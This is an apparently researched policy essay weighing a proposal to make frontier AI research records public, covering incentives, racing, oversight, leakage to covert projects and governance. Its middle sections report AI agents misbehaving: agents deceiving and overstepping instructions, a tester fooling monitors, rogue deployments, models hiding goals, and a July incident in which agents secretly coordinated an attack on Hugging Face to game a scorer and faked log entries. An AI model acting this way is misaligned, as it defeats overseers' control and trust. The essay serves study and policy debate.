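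Now suppose that all five labs find the same ten things. Publication gives them nothing new at first, and cutting research in half could leave each of them with five. They might make up some of the loss by not repeating each other's work. Outsiders can't easily tell which case is closer to the truth. The labs often catch up with each other within weeks, which suggests a lot of overlap, but it could also mean that discoveries already leak quickly or that similar computing budgets produce similar models.

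### Whether weaker incentives would be a loss

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, accepts that compulsory publication would damage companies' incentives to find the remaining algorithmic innovations, and he thinks this is a reason to reject it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, quotes his criticism at length. If the aim is to spread the benefits of AI, he would reward companies for developing useful products and customers for adopting them. He compares limiting AI's capabilities in order to spread it to using rent control to increase the supply of housing.

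Krier also cites a finding by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that algorithmic improvements have mattered less relative to computing power since companies began to scale up faster around 2018. He uses this to argue that published algorithms would interest the public less than the authors think. The same finding weakens the claim that publication would end the race, because a company could keep most of its advantage by owning more chips. But it also weakens Krier's own objection, since discouraging algorithmic research does less damage if most progress comes from elsewhere.

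The plan acknowledges that publication would weaken commercial incentives to develop algorithms and calls this "a feature, not a bug". It favors getting most progress from additional computing power, because that progress is easier to reverse. It predicts that AI will spread fast enough once it is as capable as the top human experts, and argues that racing to superintelligence to spread it faster would be a terrible mistake. It also concedes that publication and the slowdown would sharply reduce AI companies' profits in the short run.

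The plan allows for some algorithmic progress, and its proponents think it is probably impossible to solve alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to have the goals their developers intend) without producing some. But a publication rule applies equally to helpful and dangerous discoveries. A company that loses its reason to spend $300 million on a faster training method also loses its reason to spend that much on an architecture that people can understand more easily. Governments or charities could pay for the helpful research, but they would have to choose the projects and find the money.

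Krier and the authors both expect disclosure to discourage research a lot, and disagree mainly about whether that would be good. But Boudreau and Lakhani's open groups did less work and still got better results. If frontier AI research behaved the same way, there would be less reason to expect either the loss of innovation Krier fears or the slowdown the authors predict.

### Rivals who can see each other

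Publication would also change how labs behave by showing them exactly how far ahead or behind they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a model in which this knowledge makes a race more dangerous.

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

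When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and the leader is 0.4 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If it were any safer, its rival could win by abandoning safety completely. If the lead is only 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent.

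Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor the other's. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If they know both capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, which averages one third, and the average chance of disaster rises to about 67 percent.

Under total research transparency, labs would learn how close the race was, and sharing their methods would make it closer. In this model, both changes increase the danger. But the model leaves out the main features of Plan A. It has a single winner and no government that can require a minimum level of safety. It also treats capability as fixed, so the teams can't respond to publication by doing less research. The result is most relevant to a world where governments forced labs to publish but did little else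 to restrain them.

Trust between companies may also matter. In August 2026, Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, described a model of two firms that end in disaster if they never stop racing. Trust here means how likely each firm thinks the other is to be rational. The firms always race to disaster when trust is low, but two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever when it is high. The probability of an endless race falls with the square of the odds that a firm is rational, so odds ten times as good would make one roughly a hundred times less likely.

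When the firms trust each other moderately, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, and more transparency can make things worse before it makes them better. Suppose each firm would have stopped without waiting for the other. If it can now check within a few months whether its rival has stopped, it loses less by continuing until it has proof. Both may then wait, so neither stops. Once they can detect a change quickly enough, a firm gains too little from waiting, so both have a reason to stop.

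This could favour letting rivals see each other's training runs as they happen over relying on quarterly reports. Nobody has measured how fast detection would have to be, or how much frontier labs trust each other. Even if a company stopped training on the monitored campus, its rival could also suspect it of continuing elsewhere.

### Regulation would still do most of the work

According to a forum commenter, Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project has conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. The plan's design is consistent with this, since the American and Chinese governments would limit algorithmic progress directly and the authors describe the change in incentives as a second layer of defence. According to 80,000 Hours, the plan would gain time by prohibiting the rapid progress that could follow if AI systems took over AI research.

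Weaker incentives could still make regulation easier. A company that expects to own a discovery has a strong reason to argue that the discovery is safe and to lobby against a ban. If its competitors would get the discovery too, the company has less to gain from preventing a ban. A company with enough chips to profit from a shared method might still oppose the ban, so this effect would be weakest for the biggest companies, which also have the most money for lobbying.

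In the AI Futures Project's own scenario, companies can still want discoveries that they would have to publish. In its 2031 example, a Chinese company pursues continual learning while total research transparency is in force. Publication lets the rest of the world notice the work early, but governments still have to decide whether to allow it.

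## Whether public research records improve oversight

The authors recommend total research transparency mainly to help governments make decisions like this one. They expect it to give officials better advice, bring more people into safety research, expose violations and hidden loyalties, help courts check the regulator, and reveal unforeseen problems.

### What public records are supposed to improve

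Under Plan A, officials would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, when a safety method is good enough to rely on, and whether to allow, for example, a new architecture that learns from fewer examples but is easier to interpret. Today, the only technical experts who know the latest results work for the companies those officials would regulate. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, the policy researcher Peter Wildeford complains that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

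If the evidence is public, the government doesn't have to choose who reviews it. An official who doubts that an architecture is safe can read what a competitor, a university and a critic of the industry each concluded from the same experiments. She still has to work out which of them is right, and some of the analyses will come from people the companies pay. The government could instead show the evidence in confidence to rival companies and selected academics. Rivals have the expertise and a reason to report each other's recklessness, but they all have an interest in avoiding rules for the whole industry, and the government might pick the wrong academics.

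Publication would also let more people do safety research. Most people with the skills for alignment work are outside the leading labs and can't study the newest models or see recent results. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours safety research would go a lot better in the open. How many of these people could run experiments would depend on who paid for their computing time.

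Public logs should also make violations easier to spot. A company trying to hide a forbidden training run would have to guess what every competitor, academic and hobbyist might check, rather than just what a few overstretched auditors would.

Outsiders could also help enforce vague rules. Many AI companies say they try not to put too much training pressure on chains of thought, because a model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning if its training rewards that. Several have reported applying some of this pressure by accident. Outsiders now find out only if the company notices the mistake and admits it. With public training code, a competitor's engineer could read the reward rule and see whether it depended on the reasoning text. Outsiders would then know how much pressure the company had applied, though they would still disagree about how much is too much.

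The plan makes a similar argument about secret loyalties. Under filtered transparency, American auditors might overlook a political bias they shared with a company, and Chinese auditors might be too busy to notice it or might not care. With public records, the plan argues, the two governments would have to collude to keep a loyalty secret.

Even with public research records, a developer could use closed training data to give a model a hidden loyalty. Governments could publish who supplied each closed dataset, when it arrived and which models trained on it. Investigators who later found a loyalty would then know whom to question, though the record might not have helped them find it sooner.

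Judges and legislators could use the records to check the regulator. Suppose a regulator bans one company's training method, and the company says officials are punishing it for its politics. Today a court would mostly have to choose between the company's account and the regulator's. If the experiments were public, the court could ask independent experts whether the method was dangerous and whether a rival had used something similar without a ban. Their answers would help the court judge whether the ban was reasonable, but wouldn't show why the officials imposed it.

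The paper also predicts that public access will help with problems nobody has thought of yet. This is hard to test in advance, but METR's experience gives some idea of what outsiders can miss when they have to know beforehand what to look for.

### What METR could learn by asking

METR calls its Frontier Risk Report the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessment found that AI agents working inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within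 months.

METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and records of past incidents, some of which companies had reported to it privately. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their instructions or acted deceptively to complete them or appear to. METR's tester inside Anthropic, who played a misbehaving AI, disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the software would have caught him almost immediately if it had also read his notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same, because monitors can read their reasoning.

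An evaluator can learn a lot with limited access. Ajeya Cotra, the METR staff member who described the questionnaire in Planned Obsolescence, is more concerned about what the process left out. METR had to plan its argument about risk before it saw the evidence, and write questions to fill in each part. It asked about neuralese because it already knew neuralese would matter. If a company's training process contained a danger nobody at METR had thought of, the questionnaire would probably have missed it, because it had no room for open-ended questions.

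The months of confidentiality also affected the analysis. Many new considerations came up once the small group that had seen the companies' answers could discuss them with more of its peers. Under total research transparency, those conversations could have started on the first day. This is one participant's account, and she works for an organization that benefits from more access, but the delay she describes is a real drawback of reviewing evidence in private.

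How much a company redacts varies a lot. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

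According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Readers have to take much of this on trust because evidence was redacted. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it, so other experts' opinions on that evidence would have been especially useful.

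Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. Total research transparency would require labs to publish much of this information.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), another review from the same day, suggests why a second opinion matters. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

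In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants largely agree on what correct accounts look like. There is no agreed method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on the existing tests may only have learned to do well on tests. Cotra argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgments without seeing the evidence behind them.

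Even so, she doesn't expect total research transparency. In July she called it "a very tall order", because of what the companies and the United States would have to give up. She thinks a more limited regime built on outside audits is more likely. It could achieve a lot, she thinks, but it would make it harder to know whether AI systems deserve trust. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic's newer agreement with METR gives six METR staff employee-level access but still lets Anthropic redact certain details of model architecture.

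### Reading the logs after Hugging Face

METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face using the actions and raw chains of thought of agents in a lab's own experiments, the kind of material that total research transparency would make public. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings from six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

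About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack. Their reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's software would score them so they could trick it, though someone who saw only their actions might have concluded that they were stealing the test's answers. They knew the attack was outside their task, but this very rarely held them back. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found a handful that briefly considered it and none that did.

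These findings depended on how many of the agents' transcripts the investigators had.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the relevant activity | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Not yet known | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30 percent | How agents reasoned about joining in, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
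| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90 percent | How the agents' large joint projects developed, and that some agents had faked entries in their own logs |

OpenAI supplied the larger sets after the investigators pointed out the gaps, but it did not have to. It also set the dates they could investigate and agreed to only seven questions. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI let them quote 30 passages of raw reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. OpenAI also removed some details about the training and use of the main model involved.

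The investigators knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They admit that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. People wouldn't need an invitation to read a public database, but it wouldn't let them interview researchers, as the investigators could with nine at OpenAI.

Public records might also have helped before the attack. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so outsiders would have had about two months to notice if the logs had been public. They might still have missed it, since they would have been searching a huge number of logs without knowing that anything was wrong.

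One reader of the investigation suggested a narrower remedy, in which a neutral investigator would get full access and editorial independence after a serious incident, much as the US National Transportation Safety Board does after a plane crash. The law could force companies to cooperate. A company would no longer control the scope of the investigation or the redactions, and it would not have to publish its training methods, but the investigator would arrive only after something had gone wrong.

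### More text than people can read

The investigators couldn't read most of the transcripts themselves, because many ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 3 million tokens, the 1,300 transcripts contained about 3 billion words, which would take a hundred people about a year to read full time. Uploading the same text at 1 megabyte a second would take less than five hours, so publishing logs like these would be much easier than reading them.

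Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators didn't notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

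If the logs were public, other groups could repeat the analysis using other companies' models and catch some of these errors, but it would be expensive. The investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI gave them. A newspaper or university would have to pay for the computing itself, which it might do for a famous incident but probably not for an ordinary week of training.

### Research that makes a company look bad

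Publishing every result could discourage labs from looking for problems. Suppose a company tests whether its model lies to customers and finds that it does so in 5 percent of conversations. Today the company can fix the problem quietly. Under total research transparency, a competitor could publicise the figure the same day, while a company that had never run the test would avoid the bad publicity. The plan lists this among the drawbacks, along with the risk of "safety theater", in which companies avoid research that might embarrass them. It also says that filtered transparency would show such results to fewer people.

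They don't offer a remedy, but their access rule would be a partial one. Anyone could buy computing time and run the same test on every company's models, so a company couldn't protect its reputation by not testing its own. Outsiders might also think of tests that the company hadn't. For example, OpenAI's own testing failed to catch an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, or too eager to please users, and Transformer suggests that external experts might have spotted the mistake. Governments could also make some tests compulsory, and everyone could see which companies had skipped them.

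Even with public research records, outsiders would depend partly on what a company's staff chose to investigate, because staff work with the model every day and are often in the best position to notice something odd. Companies privately told METR about some of the incidents in the Frontier Risk Report. A company might be less willing to investigate such incidents if the results would be public.

### Conversations that leave no record

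Staff might also write less down. Today, an engineer who thinks a training run is going wrong might message her team about it. If she expects journalists to read the message, she may tell them in person instead, and auditors would lose a warning they could have seen under a confidential system. The databases would still contain the run, including whatever worried her, but an outsider would have to notice it without her help. Legal protection for employees who raise concerns would make some of them more willing to speak openly.

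AI agents can also change what they leave in the record when they expect someone to read it. In the July incident, some agents tried to alter their logs because they wrongly believed that the scoring software would check how they had obtained their answers. The investigators found faked entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, all of them small tests that were easy to spot. They also searched for agents that planned to distort their own chains of thought to fool the scorer, and found none. The reasoning in these logs was therefore probably still informative, but it might become less so if more capable agents knew that anyone could read it.

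### Problems that the records would not contain

Kokotajlo himself warns that some failures may stay hidden until it is too late. A very capable model that ended up with the wrong goals might realise this and behave well until it no longer needed to. The public could then study its training code, logs and test results for months without finding anything wrong.

Publication would at least let more people try to design a test that a model hiding its goals couldn't pass by pretending. They could also test checkpoints from early in training, in the hope of catching a model before it was capable of hiding its goals.

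## Who else could use the published discoveries

A covert project, a rival state, or a criminal who wanted to make a downloaded model more dangerous could copy the newest training methods from the same records that scientists would use to look for deceptive models. Cotra, who would welcome total research transparency, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the United States would have to give up a huge part of its lead over China. The plan predicts that discoveries will reach covert projects and calls this its main drawback compared with keeping research on guarded campuses.

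### How much would leak

The authors guessed what share of algorithmic progress would leak under each arrangement. The last column of the table is an illustration that they did not provide.

| Arrangement | Share that leaks (authors' guess) | What an outsider gains if the labs improve 81-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67 percent | 19-fold |
| Filtered transparency | 47 percent | 8-fold |
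| Algorithmic security | 14 percent | 1.9-fold |

The authors, who say they are not security experts, based these very rough guesses on how much progress comes from methods and how much from datasets that could stay closed. They would like experts to make more detailed forecasts, including how long the leaks would take.

The last column is based on the estimate in MIRI's draft agreement that new methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the labs would need 1/81 as much computing power after four years. Because improvements multiply, the column divides this 81-fold gain into a hundred steps that each multiply efficiency by the same amount, and an outsider learns 67, 47 or 14 of them. This is the same as applying the outsider's share to the logarithm of the gain.

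The paper lists only a "fraction leaked" and doesn't define its unit. If it means a share of the 81-fold gain itself, an outsider would get a 54-fold, 38-fold or 11-fold gain, and confining researchers to the site would look much less effective.

The percentages also leave out timing. Under total research transparency, a covert project could read about a method on the day of its first test. Under filtered transparency, it would have to wait until somebody who knew the method left the campus and talked. If that wait averaged a year, the outsider in the example would have a fivefold rather than an eightfold gain after four years.

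### What a covert project could do with them

In one branch of the scenario, China runs a covert project. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post understood this branch to mean that the project would reach superintelligence only around 2044, and asked why it would take so long. Without the deal, the open labs would have needed about a year to get there from the point where they stopped, and the covert project could read nearly everything they had discovered since then.

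One author replied that the project would be short of chips. In the branch, the project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of those are used for AI research, so the open labs have about 200 research chips for each of the project's.

In the illustration, the leaked methods would make the project's 500,000 chips as useful as 9.5 million were four years earlier. The open labs, with 100 million chips and the full 81-fold gain, would still have about 850 times as much effective computing power, or about 2,000 times as much under filtered transparency.

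But if the open labs have agreed to stop, a covert project only has to build something they have promised not to build, and that depends on its absolute number of chips. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 on about 16,000 H100s. A project with 500,000 H100s running at 30 percent of their theoretical speed could do about 5 × 10^27 operations in a year, around 50 times the threshold in California's SB 53. Its chip shortage would slow it down, perhaps by many years, but it could still train models that would have counted as frontier models in 2026.

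The project could also be bigger than the branch assumes. The day after the scenario, the AI Futures Project published *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions. A comment on it quotes the group's own estimate of how much AI computing power China could divert before the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The 80 percent range is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world total. The commenter gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and an author replied that this figure does not account for detection. Astral Codex Ten uses the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors would fail to trace, or 3 million out of 200 million. It reports that a project with that many chips would still need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

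These sizes differ by a factor of six, while in the illustration total research transparency gives a covert project only about 2.4 times as much as filtered transparency does. If both ranges are roughly right, a government worried about covert projects might gain more from finding hidden chips than from hiding research. The authors say that members of their team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the plan, and that they are still quite uncertain.

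The project may also become harder to run and hide over time. One reader understood that most AI chips break after about five years of use, and a covert project couldn't easily buy more. In their reply, the authors also expect lie detectors and better monitoring to expose any such project by 2040. This is speculative, since one of them sees only about a two-thirds chance of reliable lie detectors if AI development pauses at the level of top experts. They think inspectors would probably find a project of that size even without lie detectors, but they are less sure.

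A covert project would also make its own discoveries. While discussing a complete halt to AI research, one author imagined a covert project improving its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 during the 2030s with no public research to copy. If that is realistic, keeping the labs' research secret would delay such a project but not stop it.

### Fewer discoveries to leak

The paper's main answer to leaks is to reduce the number of discoveries through direct limits and weaker incentives. It also favours having regulators steer companies towards kinds of progress that are hard to pass on.

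One reader doubted that regulators could manage this. He described a small government agency overwhelmed by complaints about bias, unfair rules and harm to fish from an ocean data center, while companies quietly copied a technique that nobody had properly checked. He didn't expect regulation to slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

Even halving the pace would help a lot. The labs would improve ninefold in four years instead of 81-fold, and total research transparency would pass on about a 4.4-fold gain. That is less than the eightfold gain that would leak under filtered transparency without a slowdown, so in this example the slowdown protects more than secrecy does. Governments could also do both, and then only about a 2.8-fold gain would leak.

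### Who has enough chips to benefit

The illustration assumes that a method helps everyone equally, but many methods help more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with computing power. They could account for an algorithmic gain of about 6,900-fold at the frontier between 2012 and 2023, most of it from the switch to transformers. They concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than people had assumed. A hobbyist with a few chips might therefore get very little from four years of published discoveries.

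A state with 500,000 hidden chips would get much more from the published discoveries, because it could train models far larger than any in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Scale dependence therefore protects well against hobbyists and small criminal groups but poorly against the covert projects that worry the authors most.

Someone without a data center might try to link ordinary devices over the internet. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run across multiple sites has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used specialized AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and personal computers. With methods 19 times as efficient, it would take about 0.3 to 0.5 percent, or tens of millions of devices. The largest known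 networks of hijacked computers have been about that size. Such networks would be badly suited to training because the machines would have to exchange data constantly over slow connections, but the margin of safety would be much smaller than it is today.

Outsiders may also be catching up quickly already. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Developers of open-weight models can't read the leading labs' training code, so they must be finding similar methods themselves, hearing about them, or learning from the leading models' answers. If they can catch up this way within months, publication helps rivals less than the 67 percent figure suggests.

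That evidence has limits. Epoch compares test scores, and a company can train its model to do well on tests without matching the leaders in other work. Open-weight developers also have large data centers and hire in the same job market as other companies. A covert project that had to hide both its staff and its chips might fall much further behind, and would then gain more from a public database.

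### If a much more efficient method exists

Plan A relies on dangerous AI continuing to need a lot of chips. A reader who supports opening research and restricting hardware pointed out that the whole plan depends on this one assumption. He thought any sign that it was failing should be the plan's main alarm.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects a rule of total transparency to fail. In 2025 he argued that the researchers who determined how soon human-level AI would arrive were those experimenting with small models and posting their results online. Once they found the right kind of learning method, he wrote, probably tens of thousands of groups around the world would be able to train a superintelligence from scratch, without a data center that costs billions of dollars.

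The main reason to take outsiders' use of published discoveries seriously is that the human brain learns to speak from far fewer words than a chatbot does and uses about as much power as a dim light bulb. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* assumed that simulating a brain would take about 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly what one H100 chip can do. Other estimates are hundreds of times higher or lower. If the commenter's figure is right and somebody finds a learning method as good as the brain's, a covert project with 500,000 of these chips could run about half a million human-level minds, and a university with a hundred chips could run about a hundred.

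Under total research transparency, a frontier lab that stumbled on a way to build superintelligence with few chips would reveal it by testing it. Somebody else might then use the method to build superintelligence. The open labs would have far more chips, but they wouldn't use them for that if they obeyed the agreement. Astral Codex Ten accepts that if a dangerous AI could run on a university's hardware, the United States and China could no longer verify any deal, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

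The reader who quoted Byrnes used this prediction to argue for security clearances and criminal penalties. He pointed out that the United States has restricted what experts may publish about military radar since the Second World War, and has even stricter rules for nuclear weapons. He also wanted Chinese officials and researchers to work in American labs, and Americans to work in Chinese ones, because secrecy aimed at China would encourage Beijing to spend more on research.

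He didn't think secrecy would make a very efficient method safe. He estimated a 95 percent chance of human extinction within three years even if only Washington and Beijing had the method, though he did not derive that figure. He wanted secrecy to delay the discovery. Someone who shares his pessimism would accept a lot of bad regulation to gain a few more years.

Another reader, apparently the researcher Lukas Finnveden, asked how a deal would survive if the two governments knew the method and the public didn't. They can hide more chips than anyone else, so each could secretly run the method and would know that the other could too. The first reader replied that this was still better than letting everyone have the method. He may be right, but his proposal would mainly keep it from everyone else and would do little about the two governments most capable of running a covert project.

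In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one author challenges the premise, replying that sudden improvements that work with much less computing power than the frontier uses have been rare. He would worry more if somebody showed that Plan A would put much more effort into finding them. There is an argument that it would, because by the mid-2030s the scenario has huge numbers of AI systems as capable as top human experts, many of them working on alignment. A search for AI that people can understand could easily turn up a more efficient way for AI to learn. The governments would have to notice what the systems were close to finding and stop them before the first experiment became public.

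Byrnes's prediction is also a problem for those who want secrecy. If the breakthrough comes from people with small computers who already publish whatever they like, total research transparency doesn't cover them, and repealing it wouldn't stop them. To stop them, governments would have to police universities and independent researchers around the world. This is probably why Astral Codex Ten's author thinks stopping such progress entirely could require measures that seem authoritarian, and would rather finish the safety research before the problem becomes urgent.

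### Models that people have already downloaded

One reader objected that total research transparency depends on new techniques not making existing open-weight models too dangerous. Anyone who had kept a copy of an open-weight model would have access to every published training method, so a malicious user wouldn't need to train a model from scratch. Another reader replied to him but did not address this point.

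There is some evidence that such improvements can take little computing power. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues took an open-weight model from Alibaba and trained it on 1,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning written by one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft agreement would let someone keep without monitoring. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics problems. OpenAI had announced o1-preview only a few months before and had kept its training method secret.

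The experiment probably brought out abilities that the model had already acquired in its original training. Nobody has shown that a similar method could turn an old model into one that can design a biological weapon. Still, a government that allows open weights now can't know which methods will be available in 2035, and under this regime it couldn't keep them from people who have the old models.

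The published records could also help people imitate models whose weights remain secret. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning from R1, to improve smaller models made by Meta and Alibaba. If each example were 5,000 tokens long, someone could copy the whole set out of a research campus in about four and a half hours, even at 1 megabyte a second. Copying a large model's weights at that speed would take days or months.

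A reader of the AI Futures Project's post asked whether outsiders could copy models by distillation. The regime would make this easier, because anyone could request the prompts and chains of thought from the research campuses. OpenAI gave competition as one reason for hiding o1's full chain of thought from users. Withholding these transcripts would protect the models better, but METR and Redwood needed such transcripts to understand the Hugging Face attack. Limiting how many transcripts people could take off the campus might help, since investigators can have software read them there, while someone distilling a model has to take them away. That person could instead pay for computing time and train a model on the campus, but inspectors could then see it.

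### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

In computer security, publishing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because a software company can write a repair and send it to everyone. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers shouldn't assume the same is true of their work. The effect of publishing depends partly on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. It also depends on whether defenders can find a solution and how hard it is to put into practice everywhere. For example, repairing email software is much easier than stopping people from believing convincing fake messages.

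By this test, publishing a way to detect deception in a model would probably help defenders, who control most of the chips and the best models. But if a lab published a way to train a model with a tenth as many chips, defenders would have no flaw to fix. They could only look harder for hidden chips or lower the number of chips that people may keep without inspection.

Inspectors would at least learn from publication how small a covert site could be. If a lab kept a tenfold efficiency improvement secret and a covert project stole it, inspectors might keep searching for sites ten times too large. Government auditors could warn them without publishing the method, so this is a stronger reason to show the research to governments than to show it to everybody.

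Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness about safety measures and a developer's goals was plausibly good in both the short and the long run. Openness about source code and science worried him more, because it could bring competitors so close together that whoever took time for safety would lose. Plan A tries to prevent this by having governments set the pace for everyone, so whether that closeness is good depends on the deal lasting. Plan A even counts it as a benefit that companies in other countries would catch up, since no single company or government could then dominate the rest.

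### If the deal ends

One reader worried that if the deal didn't last, dozens of labs around the world might be able to build superintelligence, whereas perhaps only one or two companies could have done so before the deal. *Additional research for Plan A* mentions a related criticism from the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the plan's growing stock of chips "dry tinder" because companies could quickly turn them to forbidden research if regulation broke down. Even if the two governments destroyed the new data centers, every country would still have the discoveries and any surviving chips.

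Another reader concluded that governments should prefer a plan they can change later. A government that starts with filtered transparency can open its archive whenever it likes, but no government can take back discoveries published under total research transparency. This is a good argument for caution, but its strength depends on the leak estimates. If nearly half of the progress leaks under filtered transparency anyway, the government loses much of what it hoped to keep secret.

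Publishing everything a year late would be a compromise. In the illustration, if nothing leaked sooner, an outsider's gain after four years would fall from 19-fold to about ninefold, close to the figure for filtered transparency. But the public would also see the evidence about a dangerous training run a year late, when the model might already be in use.

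## Who decides what is withheld or banned, and who checks

Under any version of the rule, somebody would have to decide which records to withhold and what to do about a dangerous discovery. Plan A leaves much of this open. *Additional research for Plan A* says the team discussed the structure of American AI regulation only briefly and is especially uncertain about it, because it is a social and political question outside their expertise. They would like other people to propose improvements.

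### Which projects have to publish

The rule would cover every frontier project, but the description of the regime gives no numerical threshold for what counts as one. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the agreement would begin with the United States and China and eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries could check what it was doing.

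A law could use computing power to decide which models it covers, as California does at 10^26 operations. Inspectors can check such a limit, but it goes out of date as methods improve. If efficiency tripled each year, a lab could match a 10^26-operation model after four years with about 10^24 operations, and wouldn't have to publish anything. Legislators could keep lowering the limit, but the law would then cover more and more universities and start-ups.

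Spending is another possible test of which developers a rule should cover. ARI (2026) limits its federal plan to a handful of well-funded developers. The plan would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would give legislators a reason to reconsider the threshold. A spending test would not cover a small company with an unusually efficient method. A test of what a model can do would cover that company, but only once the model existed, when most of the research would already have happened in private.

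Countries might also compete to have the loosest definition. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests an international agency to monitor rules based on computing power, and a ban on exporting advanced chips to any country whose rules the agency has not certified.

### Who keeps the records

Plan A's authors don't name anyone to run the databases that would hold the campus machines' logs.

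If each company kept its own records, it could delete an embarrassing one. If the two governments each held a copy, neither could change a record without the other noticing. Neither government should hold the model weights, so each could keep full copies of the open records and only digital fingerprints of the closed ones. An independent archive could hold another copy in case the two governments agreed to delete a record.

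How long the archive keeps records also matters, because a hidden loyalty might be discovered years after training. Text is cheap to store. A platform whose agents write 6 megabytes a second would fill about ten large hard drives a year. Saved copies of models take far more space, so someone would have to choose which to keep.

### Who rules on exceptions

Plan A doesn't name a body to rule on which records fall under its loosely worded exception for sensitive information.

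The company could decide and publish its reasons, as California allows for redactions. This is quick, but Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most informative, which suggests that companies would use this power to withhold important evidence. A regulator or a panel that includes outside scientists could decide instead, but either would be slower and would need a rule for what happens to a record before the decision is made.

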